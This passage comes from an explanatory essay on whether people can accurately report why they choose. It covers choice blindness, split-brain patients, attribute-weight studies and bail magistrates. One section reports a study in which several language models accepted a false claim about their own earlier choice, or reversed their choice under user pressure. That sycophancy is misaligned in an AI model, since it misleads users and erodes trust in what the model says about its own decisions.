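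Participants also object more when they trust the experimenter less. In Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues' *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), 77 students chose between faces on a computer and explained each choice by clicking a button. One of the buttons said "I chose the other card". For two of the three groups, the program seemed to crash halfway through, and an actor posing as a researcher either fixed it confidently or admitted that he didn't really have the skills. At the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher clicked that button, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who saw no crash. By the last swap, the groups no longer differed significantly. Two further experiments, in which people heard or read about the researchers' competence beforehand, found a similar effect that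 also faded.

The students could object by clicking a button, without accusing anyone to his face, and most still didn't, which makes politeness a less likely explanation for their silence. Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a faint sense of error, which people report only if it is strong enough to overcome their trust in the experiment. On this account, a silent participant may have a slight doubt but blame her own memory, because she assumes that the researchers know what they are doing.

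People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), participants rejected with very high confidence a face they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action. People seem to work out what they chose partly from what they remember doing.

People detect far more swaps when they are helped to describe how they made their choice. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment, but for some choices an expert interviewer guided the participant through a description of how she had chosen. With this help, people detected 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% without it, according to Marchant and colleagues. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that we are usually unaware of our decision processes but can become aware of them through specific mental acts. However,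 a participant only needs to know which face she picked to detect a swap, so the guided description may have fixed the face in her memory without revealing why it appealed to her.

Familiarity may help for the same reason. Grassi and colleagues cite one experiment in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of swaps, and another in which people caught almost every change to their answers about their own misbehaviour, such as cheating in an exam. But the evidence is mixed on whether people notice more when a choice matters to them personally, and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports no such effect.

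### People and language models rating AI answers

Companies that develop language models pay people to compare pairs of AI answers, then train the models to write the kind of answer those people prefer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a preprint from March 2026, Wu tested whether people doing this task would notice if their choice was swapped. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs. On the page after four of these comparisons, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked why. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

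One question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. Wu then showed the participant the other answer, which included the false claim that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate information".

But only 42 of the 200 reasons (21%) clearly drew on the swapped text. Another 69 (34.5%) drew on the answer the person had actually chosen, and 71 (35.5%), such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to assign to either. Language models sorted the reasons, with some manual checking.

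Wu treats the 69 as a sign of implicit memory. A simpler explanation is that these people remembered why they had chosen an answer and typed that reason without rereading the page. If so, they missed the swap but gave true reasons. Nine others never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so here too some of the people who stayed silent had noticed it. Many raters may also have had no strong preference. Their choices agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

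Wu argues that unstable preferences like these threaten the training of AI systems. Wu reversed some of the human choices in a dataset and used it to train reward models, which learn to score answers as people would. Between a sixth and a third of the choices had to be reversed to halve the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The usual accuracy test barely detected the problem. When a tenth of the choices were reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. When half were reversed, picking the highest-scoring answer was no better than picking at random.

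This shows what effect wrong labels would have, but not that raters give wrong labels. A rating site records the rater's original choice, and normally nobody swaps it afterwards, so a rater who would have missed a swap has still given the label she intended.

Wu also gave fifteen language models a parallel test. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in between 4% and 33%. Wu repeated the test with models that had stated their choice without giving reasons. DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, went from accepting 1.5% of the false claims to 51.7%. Three other models also accepted significantly more, one accepted fewer, and six still caught nearly all of them. Wu writes in the summary that removing the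 reasoning makes blindness surge to over 50%, but that figure comes from DeepSeek-R1 alone.

The comparison with people is loose because each model's choice was still in the text it was processing, as if a person had her first answer in front of her. Forgetting therefore can't explain DeepSeek-R1's errors, but a tendency to go along with the user might. In another condition, the user correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Half of the thirteen models with valid results gave way in at least 91% of trials, including models that had reliably corrected the calm false statement. The fifteen models included small and older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

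### Split-brain patients

A person in a choice-blindness experiment could in principle remember what she chose, but in split-brain patients, the part of the brain that produces the explanation may never have received the relevant information. Surgeons have cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. What a patient sees to the left of where he is looking then goes only to the right hemisphere, which usually can't produce speech.

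Gazzaniga and LeDoux (1978), in *The Integrated Mind*, describe a patient, P.S. They showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The shovel went with the snow, but his left hemisphere, which produced the answer, had no information about the snow.

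Gazzaniga went on to argue that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which also makes up explanations for what we do in ordinary life. The evidence from P.S. is too limited to support that claim. Very few people have had this operation, and they had severe epilepsy before it. P.S. may also have offered a sensible guess because an experimenter was waiting for an answer. In most people, the two hemispheres constantly exchange information, so the cause of an action isn't normally cut off from speech.

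Scientists also disagree about how completely the operation divides the mind. In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) found that two patients could report the presence and location of an object on either side of their vision, whether they answered by speaking or with either hand. But they couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. Volz and colleagues (2018) replied that one hemisphere may pick up hints from movements the other controls. If they are right, patients may answer correctly by observing their own behaviour, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their choices.

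### Moral dumbfounding

In *Moral Dumbfounding*, an unpublished but widely cited manuscript, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000) told students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned dangers such as inbreeding or emotional harm, the interviewer pointed out that the story rules these out. Many gave up these reasons but said they still knew it was wrong, though they couldn't explain why. Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgments come from quick intuitions, and that people mostly think of reasons afterwards.

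Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) disputed this in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*. They found that many people didn't believe the story's assurance that nobody would be hurt. Others thought breaking a moral norm like the one against incest was wrong in itself. Either belief is a reason to condemn the siblings, whatever the interviewer says. Once the researchers excluded people who held either belief, hardly any dumbfounding remained.

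McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020) replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* that people may endorse a reason on a questionnaire without having based their judgment on it. They tested whether people could state the reason themselves and whether they applied it consistently to other cases. For example, someone who condemns the siblings because of a small risk of harm should also object to other activities with a similar risk. Many participants failed these tests, and dumbfounding reappeared.

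Consistency is a better test than endorsement, but it doesn't establish what caused the judgment, since people can apply a real reason inconsistently. A more direct test would vary the risk of harm in the story and see whether people's verdicts change. Dumbfounded people also don't seem to belong in the same category as people who praise a photograph they didn't choose. A student who says "I don't know why, I just think it's wrong" has failed to justify her judgment, but she may be accurately describing how she reached it.

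### How common are false reasons?

Choice-blindness experiments and the test of P.S. show that people can give a fluent reason without access to the cause. Like Nisbett and Wilson's studies, they don't measure how often this makes people's explanations wrong when nobody intervenes.

Suppose a woman chooses one of two faces and a moment later can't remember why. She looks at the photograph, notices the earrings, and says she liked them. If an experimenter has swapped the photographs and only the rejected face wears earrings, she must be wrong. Without a swap, the same guess could well be right, because she is looking at the face that attracted her. To find out how often such guesses are right, researchers have to study choices they haven't swapped and compare the reasons people give with what actually affects those choices.

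## When can people report accurately how they chose?

Many choices involve trading one feature against another. Someone renting a flat may want space, a good kitchen and a quiet street, but rarely gets all three. A feature's attribute weight is how much it counts in her choice. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues tested whether people know their own weights. Of the 1,144 participants, 723 made choices and explained them, while the other 421 watched someone else's choices and tried to explain those.

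### Inferring weights from choices

Each decider made 100 choices between two options, shown in a table listing nine attributes. Two groups chose between imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A third group chose between real films, with attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and later had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked. The researchers waited until after the last choice to ask people how much they had cared about each attribute and how they had combined the attributes.

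The attributes varied from pair to pair, so the choices show which ones mattered. If a tenant keeps choosing the larger home even when its kitchen is worse, size must matter more to her than the kitchen. To quantify this, the researchers scaled each attribute from 0 to 1 and gave it a weight between −1 and 1. A negative weight means more of the attribute makes a home less appealing. A home's value V is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by its weight.

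People don't always take the option with the higher value, so the model predicts only how likely they are to choose it:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(V_A − V_B)))

If the two values are equal, the probability is 50%. The number b measures how consistently the person follows the values. A computer then looks for the weights and the b that best fit her 100 choices.

Suppose a tenant has weights of 0.8 for size, 0.4 for the kitchen, 0 for the garden and −0.2 for traffic. Flats A and B have identical kitchens and gardens, so we can ignore those features. A is slightly larger (0.6 against 0.5) but is on the busiest kind of road (1 against 0). A is worth 0.48 − 0.20 = 0.28 and B is worth 0.40. If b is 10, she will choose B about 77% of the time.

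Not everyone does this much arithmetic, even roughly, and Morris and colleagues allowed for three common shortcuts. Some people decide based on a single attribute. Some use several but treat them as equally important. Others consider only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. The third shortcut would reverse the tenant's choice, because A would get the full 0.8 for being even slightly larger and lose only 0.2 for the traffic.

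Full weighing and the possible combinations of these shortcuts make six methods, since nobody can use a single attribute and also weigh several equally. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices and penalised the more flexible ones because they can fit almost any choices. They also tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they knew. It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

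### Scoring a report

The tenant now says how much she cared about each attribute.

| Attribute | Inferred weight | Reported weight | Size of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Kitchen | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Garden | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Traffic | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Her mean error is 0.15. To find the correlation, we subtract each column's average (0.25 for the inferred weights, 0.3 for the reported ones) from its entries, multiply the results row by row and add the products, which gives 0.38. We then divide by the square root of 0.59 × 0.26, the two columns' sums of squares after the subtraction, and get a correlation of about 0.97.

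Her errors can be sizeable even with a correlation this high, because correlation measures only whether the two columns rise and fall together. If she had reported half of every inferred weight, the correlation would be 1, but her mean error would rise to 0.175.

She also makes an important mistake that the 0.97 does not show. She says traffic made no difference, and the weights she reports favor flat A over flat B, by 0.36 to 0.30. In fact she usually chooses B, and traffic is the reason, so she would miss the cause if asked about that choice.

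### How accurate people were

Most people described their weights well, as these averages from Morris and colleagues show.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of reported and inferred weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
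| Mean error, on the scale from −1 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row matters because anyone who decided on size alone could get a perfect correlation just by naming size. About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. Including these people raised the averages only slightly. The third row addresses a similar problem, that people might score well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored.

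The reason people did worse with films is less clear. Single-attribute choosers can't explain the gap, because it is just as large without them. Part of it may come from how the weights were measured. If films with good plots also tend to have good dialogue, it is hard to tell from a person's choices which of the two she cares about, so the inferred weights will be less reliable.

People knew less about their method than about their weights. Guessing among the six methods would succeed one time in six, so 35% to 47% is well above chance, but more than half of the participants still described at least one part of how they chose differently from the fitted model. Some of them may have been right, because the model sometimes misidentified the simulated choosers too.

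Accuracy varied widely around these averages, from near-perfect reports to ones worse than chance. Some of this variation is noise, because nine attributes are too few to measure any one person's accuracy precisely. Morris and colleagues looked for factors that might explain the rest, including reasoning ability, attention, experience of choosing homes or films, and people's own ratings of how well they understand themselves. None reliably predicted accuracy, so a person's belief that they understand their decisions well is little reason to trust their account of them.

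### Deciders and observers

People may report accurately how they chose by inferring it from their own behavior rather than by introspecting. Morris and colleagues compare introspection to hearing a song in your head, and inference to working out that there must be a song because you notice yourself humming. After 100 choices, a tenant might have noticed that she kept choosing the bigger homes.

To test this, they matched each of the 421 observers with one decider. The observer saw the same pairs of options, was told after seven seconds which option the decider had chosen, and had to click on it before moving on. At the end, the observer answered the same questions about the decider's weights and method. Observers earned a bonus for accuracy and deciders didn't, which should have favoured the observers.

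The deciders were still more accurate than the observers. Their correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at roughly 0.63 and 0.32. Deciders were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the whole method correctly. This is a much better test than the one with the crisis-centre applicant, because each observer had watched a particular person decide 100 times.

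A stranger's 0.63 is quite good, though. Anyone who watches people choose homes can work out much of what they could say about how they choose, and some of the people choosing may have reached their answers the same way, by observing their own choices.

The deciders' advantage also doesn't have to come from introspection. A woman who knows from long experience that she hates small rooms could report giving size a heavy weight without having observed anything about these 100 choices. Morris and colleagues think such knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to their decider. Similar observers should have done better if both were relying on ideas common among people like them. But neither result rules out that deciders relied on preferences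 they had known about since childhood and that aren't particularly common in their demographic group.

Whether the decider introspects or draws on what she knows about herself matters less to someone who only wants a correct explanation. Either way, the decider can supply information that an outsider with a full record of her choices does not have. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that this could happen, but their theory gave little reason to expect it so often.

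Specialists didn't expect it either. Morris and colleagues described the experiment on homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. Senior faculty did worst, predicting 0.32 on average. But the same experts predicted that 36% of people would describe their own method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

### Why older studies found less insight

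The experts had some reason to be pessimistic, because most earlier studies of this kind of choice had found lower accuracy. Morris and colleagues think this is partly because researchers in the 1970s and 1980s inferred weights by assuming that everyone added up weighted attributes. Only 40% of participants in the 2025 study did so.

If an analyst assumes weighted addition for a tenant who notices only which flat is larger, and not by how much, he will infer the wrong weights and may mark her correct report as an error. A tenant who looks only at size is less of a problem, because her method is weighted addition with the other eight weights set to zero. The analyst can still infer her weights correctly if he has enough of her choices. If he has too few, chance patterns will lead him to infer small weights on attributes she never looked at, and her truthful answer that only size mattered will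 look like poor insight.

So the old assumption probably made people look less self-aware than they were, but it is hard to say by how much. The earlier studies also differed in that most used small groups of students, and the choices had no consequences for the people making them.

### What the tables leave out

The experiment made accurate reporting easier, because the table named all nine attributes that were supposed to matter and the questions afterwards used the same names. A real tenant viewing a flat may be swayed by the light in the hallway or a smell on the stairs without ever putting it into words. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of attributes that nobody has listed for them.

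The researchers also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were making their choices, without saying that questions would follow, and made them wait seven seconds before each choice. They excluded about a fifth of the people they recruited to make choices, for reasons such as failing comprehension questions, admitting to inattention, or giving incoherent answers about whether more of an attribute was good or bad. These exclusions are sensible, but they probably removed some of the worst reporters. The results therefore show how well attentive people can report how they chose under good conditions.

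Making 100 low-stakes choices in a row may push people towards simple rules, which are easy to report. Morris and colleagues reply that people who used more complicated methods were still fairly accurate, and that the repetition could equally have made choosing automatic and so harder to report. They regard their figures as a lower limit, because any mistake in the fitted model adds noise and makes accurate reports look less accurate. The model assumes, for example, that the weight a person gives each feature stays constant, and that traffic matters just as much for a home with a garden as for one without.

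Their figures also cover only a person's general rules. No participant had to explain a particular choice, such as taking the left-hand home in round 62. The tenant with the 0.97 correlation knows her rules well but would still be wrong about flat B.

People may be less candid, or less curious, about how they chose when the choice involves other people. A loan officer who weighs applicants' addresses has reasons not to notice doing so, and further reasons not to mention it, that someone comparing kitchens and gardens doesn't have.

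At least one later experiment points the other way. For the undergraduate thesis *What You Bring to the Table*, Farber (2026) gave 471 students and paid adults 27 choices between two foods. The foods differed on nine attributes, some related to nutrition and others to qualities such as taste and texture. The participants also ranked the attributes. Only 12.9% gave the top rank to the attribute that appeared to matter most in their choices, barely above the one in nine (about 11%) that guessing would produce.

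This is a harsher test, since someone with two almost equal favourites can easily fail it. Twenty-seven choices are also few for estimating nine weights. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that accurate measurement of individuals required about that many. But noise would have to be extreme to account for the whole result. If 27 choices revealed a person's true favourite even half the time, people with perfect self-knowledge would have matched about half the time. A better explanation may be that many participants had no stable favourite. Farber could not classify 53.8% of participants as using any systematic strategy, and someone who doesn't follow a rule cannot describe one correctly. The thesis is weak evidence that people lack insight into food choices, but it is a good reason not to assume that 0.80 applies to all choices.

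### Thinking aloud and guided attention

All of these participants explained themselves afterwards, when they might have forgotten much of what they had thought. According to Ericsson and Simon's account of memory, it should help to have people think aloud, saying whatever comes to mind while they decide. A recording of the tenant might include "bigger, but that's a busy road", and so preserve evidence that traffic influenced her, which she later left out.

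Thinking aloud would not directly show how much weight she gives each feature, because someone can mention the kitchen in every round but rarely choose because of it. The method also can't capture an influence that never comes to mind. It has not yet been tested in this setting, and Morris and colleagues suggest trying it next to find out whether people are aware of the process as it happens.

A more ambitious idea is that people can learn to notice more of their mental processes. In a well-known experiment, people concentrating on something else fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene, though they could easily see the gorilla if they looked for it. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (Morris, 2025) proposes that we miss many of our mental processes for the same reason. If so, some of what psychologists call unconscious is only unattended, and people could become aware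 of it with training. Morris does not extend this to every process. People are unlikely to learn to observe how their brains compute depth from two flat images, but they might notice that they judged murders to be common because examples came to mind easily.

Much of therapy and meditation is based on the assumption that people can learn to introspect more accurately. People who practise them often report greater insight, but this is poor evidence because the new reports could also be confabulated. Morris finds some better evidence. In some studies, people who had been told to attend to their automatic likes and dislikes reported them accurately, judging by a later computer test. In others, people made visual judgments, rated their confidence each time and got feedback on how well their confidence matched their success. Their confidence became more accurate, even in a memory task they had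 not practised. The interviews that helped people detect swapped photographs are further evidence. Morris calls all this "suggestive at best", because any of these methods might have improved people's guesses about themselves rather than their access to their own mental processes.

Telling someone to look inward may not be enough to get an accurate report. Specialist interviewers can spend half an hour helping a person describe a single moment, and people new to giving such descriptions are very bad at it. They drift into theories about why people in general do such things, or into justifying what they did.

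Morris describes how an experiment could test whether introspection training gives people better access to the causes of their choices or only makes them better at guessing those causes. People tend to like things they have seen before, but usually deny that familiarity influenced them. A trainee who started to mention familiarity might only have learned that psychologists expect it. But the effect disappears if a picture is shown several times in a row, which hardly anyone would guess. A person with real access should therefore report the influence of familiarity only when the showings are spread out. Researchers could also give observers the same training, and check whether it helps people explain their own choices more than it helps them explain someone else's. Until someone runs these tests, introspection training remains a plausible idea with little support.

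### Influences people never considered

The shoppers who praised identical stockings and the tenants who knew their own weights can both be typical, because the two experiments tested different things. In the choices between homes, Morris and colleagues randomly decided which home went on the left, so that position could not distort the weights, and they left position out of their models. A tenant who leaned slightly towards the left-hand home could therefore have reported all nine weights perfectly and still have missed an influence on her choices. And a shopper who cared more about sheerness than colour might well have been able to say so.

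The most likely explanation for the conflicting findings is that people often know how much weight they gave to the attributes they considered, but miss influences they never considered. This explanation partly fits the 1977 theory of plausible causes.

However, people can know about a fact without considering it. They knew about the crisis-centre applicant's looks and the teacher's accent, but still misjudged how these were connected to how much they liked each person. People seem to report most accurately when they treat a feature as a reason for or against an option, as a tenant does with size, and less accurately when it affects their impression of everything else.

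The boundary between what people can and cannot report accurately may not be fixed. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues point out in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* that researchers often presume people are unaware of their biases but have seldom tested this directly. In a conference talk, *Introspecting visual biases*, Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026) reported that people could successfully introspect on biases in how they see, which most researchers had assumed people could not do.

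Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment to test this reconciliation. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes, so researchers could add one to the table of homes and ask people how they chose. If a cue drew the tenant's eye to the kitchens and raised the weight she gave them from 0.4 to 0.6, she might correctly report the 0.6 without being aware of the cue. "I cared a lot about the kitchen" would then be a true account of her choice, but it wouldn't explain why she cared so much.

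## How well do professionals explain their decisions, and does having to give reasons help?

The people who chose between homes and films had no training in making those choices and didn't have to justify them to anyone. An AI system that decides on loans or bail would assist or replace someone who makes such decisions regularly, so the fair comparison is with that person. Professionals know which factors are supposed to count, and many have had to defend their decisions. This might make them better at explaining themselves, but it also gives them respectable reasons to cite when something else influenced them.

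### Bail decisions by English magistrates

When an English court adjourns a criminal case, magistrates decide whether to release the defendant until the next hearing, release them on conditions such as living at a certain address, or keep them in custody. In *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami (2001) gave invented cases to 81 magistrates, most of them part-time lay people rather than lawyers. Each case stated nine facts: the defendant's sex, race, age, offence, record and community ties, the strength of the evidence, what the prosecution asked for, and what the police had decided about bail. The magistrates also ranked these facts by importance.

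Dhami tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions on 27 cases with three rules. A weighing rule adds up the weights of all the facts that count against the defendant and predicts a punitive decision (custody or conditional bail) if the total reaches a threshold. A counting rule does the same but gives every fact equal weight. Dhami's own rule, the "matching heuristic", starts with one fact and predicts a punitive decision if that fact counts against the defendant. If it doesn't, the rule may check a second or third fact before predicting unconditional bail.

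One case involved an 18-year-old who faced a fairly serious charge but had no previous convictions, a good bail record and strong community ties. Under the weighing rule for one magistrate, he scored 2.84 points, below the threshold of 3.52, so the rule wrongly predicted unconditional bail. The matching heuristic used only the charge and correctly predicted a punitive decision. For 61 of the 81 magistrates, the best version of the heuristic used a single fact.

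| Rule | Correct on the 27 cases used to fit it | Correct on seven other cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching heuristic | 74% | 66% |
| Weighing | 74% | 59% |
| Counting | 69% | 63% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so none of the rules did very well, and the heuristic's lead is small. *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* (Leiser and Schatzberg, 2008) compared the heuristic with weighing rules on 639 traffic-court files and did not find it superior. These results make it doubtful that most magistrates decide on one fact.

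Dhami compared the order in which magistrates ranked the facts by importance with the order inferred from their decisions, and the average rank correlation was only 0.09. Of the 61 magistrates whose decisions best fitted a single fact, 13 had ranked that fact first, while about seven would have done so by guessing. Magistrates tended to overstate the importance of factors the law tells them to consider and understate that of others, such as the defendant's sex.

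More experienced magistrates did no better, and the nine paid, legally qualified magistrates did about as badly as the lay ones. Magistrates rated their confidence at 8.3 out of 10 on average, but the more confident ones were no more consistent when they judged the same case twice. In another of Dhami's studies, extra information about defendants made magistrates more confident without changing their decisions.

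These figures probably make magistrates look less self-aware than they are. Dhami had only 27 decisions from each magistrate, far fewer than the 100 choices that Morris and colleagues used. Some of the fitted rules look like noise. A rule about community ties best fitted ten magistrates' decisions, but for three of them the rule was harsher on defendants with strong ties, which is hard to believe. The fitting could easily have picked the wrong rule for a magistrate who truthfully said that the charge mattered most.

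Dhami also observed 342 real hearings in two courts, where the simple rules worked much better. In one court, a rule that checked the prosecution's request, the previous court's decision and the police's decision predicted about 95% of the decisions held back to test it. In the other, a rule that checked for similar previous convictions, then the police's decision and the previous court's, predicted 92%. About half the magistrates returned a questionnaire on what mattered to them. None mentioned the police's decision, and only two mentioned the prosecution's request.

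In a later article, *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), Dhami concluded that the courts were "passing the buck" to the police, the prosecution and earlier courts. The observations can't quite establish this, because magistrates and police may have responded to the same facts. A rule based on the police's decisions would then predict the magistrates' decisions even if the magistrates ignored the police. The article reports that the earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case, which counts against this explanation, but the thesis reports a substantial correlation between the police's decisions and defendants' records. A proper test would show magistrates the same case with a different prosecution request.

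*Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* used similar methods to infer how Irish general practitioners weighed facts about patients with chronic back pain. The doctors gave more weight to current pain and mobility when judging how severe a case was now, and more to the patient's motivation when predicting future disability. Models of individual doctors' judgments accounted for an average of 78% of the variation in the severity judgments and 71% in the predictions. The judgments were regular enough to check a doctor's stated reasons against, but the inferred weights alone don't show whether doctors know them. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a plan for a study of treatment decisions, points out that a model can predict a physician's judgments accurately without showing what the physician was thinking.

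### Defendants' faces

Magistrates can consider the prosecution's request if someone asks about it, but *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) looked for influences that nobody had thought to ask about. The study used data on 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail. By law, this decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or reoffend.

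Researchers trained a model to predict judges' decisions to jail defendants using only the pixels of the defendants' police photographs. Much of what judges do is hard to predict from any of the data, but the photograph accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in jailing. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the worst-rated photographs 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the best-rated ones. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

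Race, skin colour, age and sex did not explain most of this, and neither did ratings of how attractive or trustworthy the defendants looked. To find out what the model was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan used software to alter synthetic faces, raising or lowering the predicted chance of jail while changing as little else as possible. People online learned to tell which face in each pair the model rated as more likely to go to jail, then described the difference. Many said that one face looked better groomed. When the researchers held grooming constant and repeated the procedure, people noticed that some faces were wider or heavier. Judges jailed the least well-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points more often than the best-groomed quarter, and the least heavy-faced quarter 7 points more often than the heaviest-faced. Both patterns were new to staff at a public defender's office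 and a legal aid society.

Appearance may not have caused the judges' decisions, because judges also hear from police and lawyers, and something said in court could be related to how a defendant looks. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this indirectly by asking ordinary people to act as judges, using case files with randomly altered photographs. The participants were also more likely to jail defendants who looked less well groomed or less heavy-faced, so appearance can influence such decisions, at least when ordinary people make them.

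Nobody asked the judges for their reasons either. But if appearance did influence them, they would be very unlikely to mention it, since even people who work with these courts had not thought of it. A judge might then accurately report how much weight she gave to the charge and the defendant's record, and still leave out an influence that mattered more than whether the crime was violent.

### Anchors in sentencing

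Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe an experiment with trial judges who had more than 15 years of experience on average. The judges read about a crime and considered a prosecutor's demand for a sentence of either 34 or 12 months, knowing that a computer science student was playing the prosecutor. Those who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer, which is over a third of the 22-month difference between the demands.

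In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) told legal professionals that a prosecutor's sentencing demand was random, but it still influenced their sentences. In another experiment, the demand influenced sentences even though the participants had produced the number themselves by throwing dice. A judge could reasonably treat a real prosecutor's demand as information about the crime, but a number from a dice throw gives no information about it.

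The wider evidence mostly supports the claim that anchors affect legal decisions. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, combined 29 studies with a total of 8,549 participants. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those without one. They also found signs that studies with weak results may have gone unpublished, which would make these averages too high. Most of the studies concern civil damages. Research on criminal sentences is much scarcer, and Bystranowski and colleagues name the experiments by Englich and her collaborators as the notable exception. The dice result therefore has less independent support than its fame suggests. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which combined over 2,600 results from all fields, found a large effect overall, but a smaller effect or none when people merely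 happened to see a number.

Anchors seem to change the number a court chooses more than they change its view of the case. Bystranowski and colleagues cite experiments in which a higher claim led to higher damages without making the injury seem any worse. They also describe a theory of punitive damages which holds that jurors largely agree about how outrageous the conduct was and how much they want to punish it, but have no natural way to turn those judgments into dollars. Jurors would then be like the students who knew they valued a keyboard above a trackball but couldn't have said why they offered $56. A judge may be able to explain accurately why a robbery deserves more prison than a theft, but not why it deserves 30 months rather than 22.

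### Disagreement on identical cases

The magistrates in Dhami's study all read the same 27 cases and did not agree unanimously on any of them. On the average case, 31% departed from the most common decision, and on the most divisive case, half did. (The true average may be higher, because Dhami also reports that the average magistrate departed from the most common decision on about 15 of the 27 cases, or 55%.) Some of this variation was inconsistency rather than disagreement about principle. When seven of the cases came up again, only 29 of the 81 magistrates repeated their earlier decisions on all seven.

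A stated reason can't fully explain a decision if another professional gives the same reason for the opposite decision. Suppose two magistrates read the file of a man who has strong community ties but is charged with burglary. One grants him bail and the other sends him to jail, and both write, "I considered the seriousness of the charge and the defendant's ties to the community." Both may be telling the truth, but their reason fits either outcome equally well, so it doesn't explain why he went to jail rather than home. If the magistrate who jailed him had written, "I never bail anyone charged with burglary, whatever their ties," that would explain it, because the other magistrate evidently doesn't follow that rule.

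Both magistrates may know perfectly well how they weigh the facts and just weigh them differently, so their disagreement doesn't mean that either is confabulating. But the facts in the file can't explain why they reached different decisions, because both read the same file. The man is in jail partly because of which magistrate he appeared before, and no magistrate would think to write that down as a reason.

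### Answering to someone else

Having to give reasons might improve decisions even if it doesn't make the reasons any truer, because people who expect to justify themselves may think more carefully. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), and found that the effect depends heavily on who is asking and when. People thought harder and more self-critically mainly if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves. It also helped if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, cared about accuracy and about how people reached their decisions, and had not revealed its own views. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards it, and those who learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves tend to defend what they have already done.

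Researchers distinguish answering for the process (did you consider the evidence properly?) from answering for the outcome (did it turn out well?). In most early experiments, answering for the process helped more. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people who had to answer for how they decided were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing course of action. People who answer for outcomes have more reason to keep going in the hope of being proved right.

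Later work complicates this. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. People held accountable for their accuracy forecast better than those held accountable for their process, and the gap grew over time. But process accountability led people to share more useful knowledge with others.

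Forecasters soon find out whether they were right, so it is reasonable to judge them by outcomes. Bail courts get much more lopsided feedback. If a magistrate releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone may hear about it, but if she jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody finds out. Judging her only by visible outcomes would push her towards jailing people, or towards doing whatever the prosecution asked so that someone else shares the blame. For decisions like these, it seems better to ask about the process.

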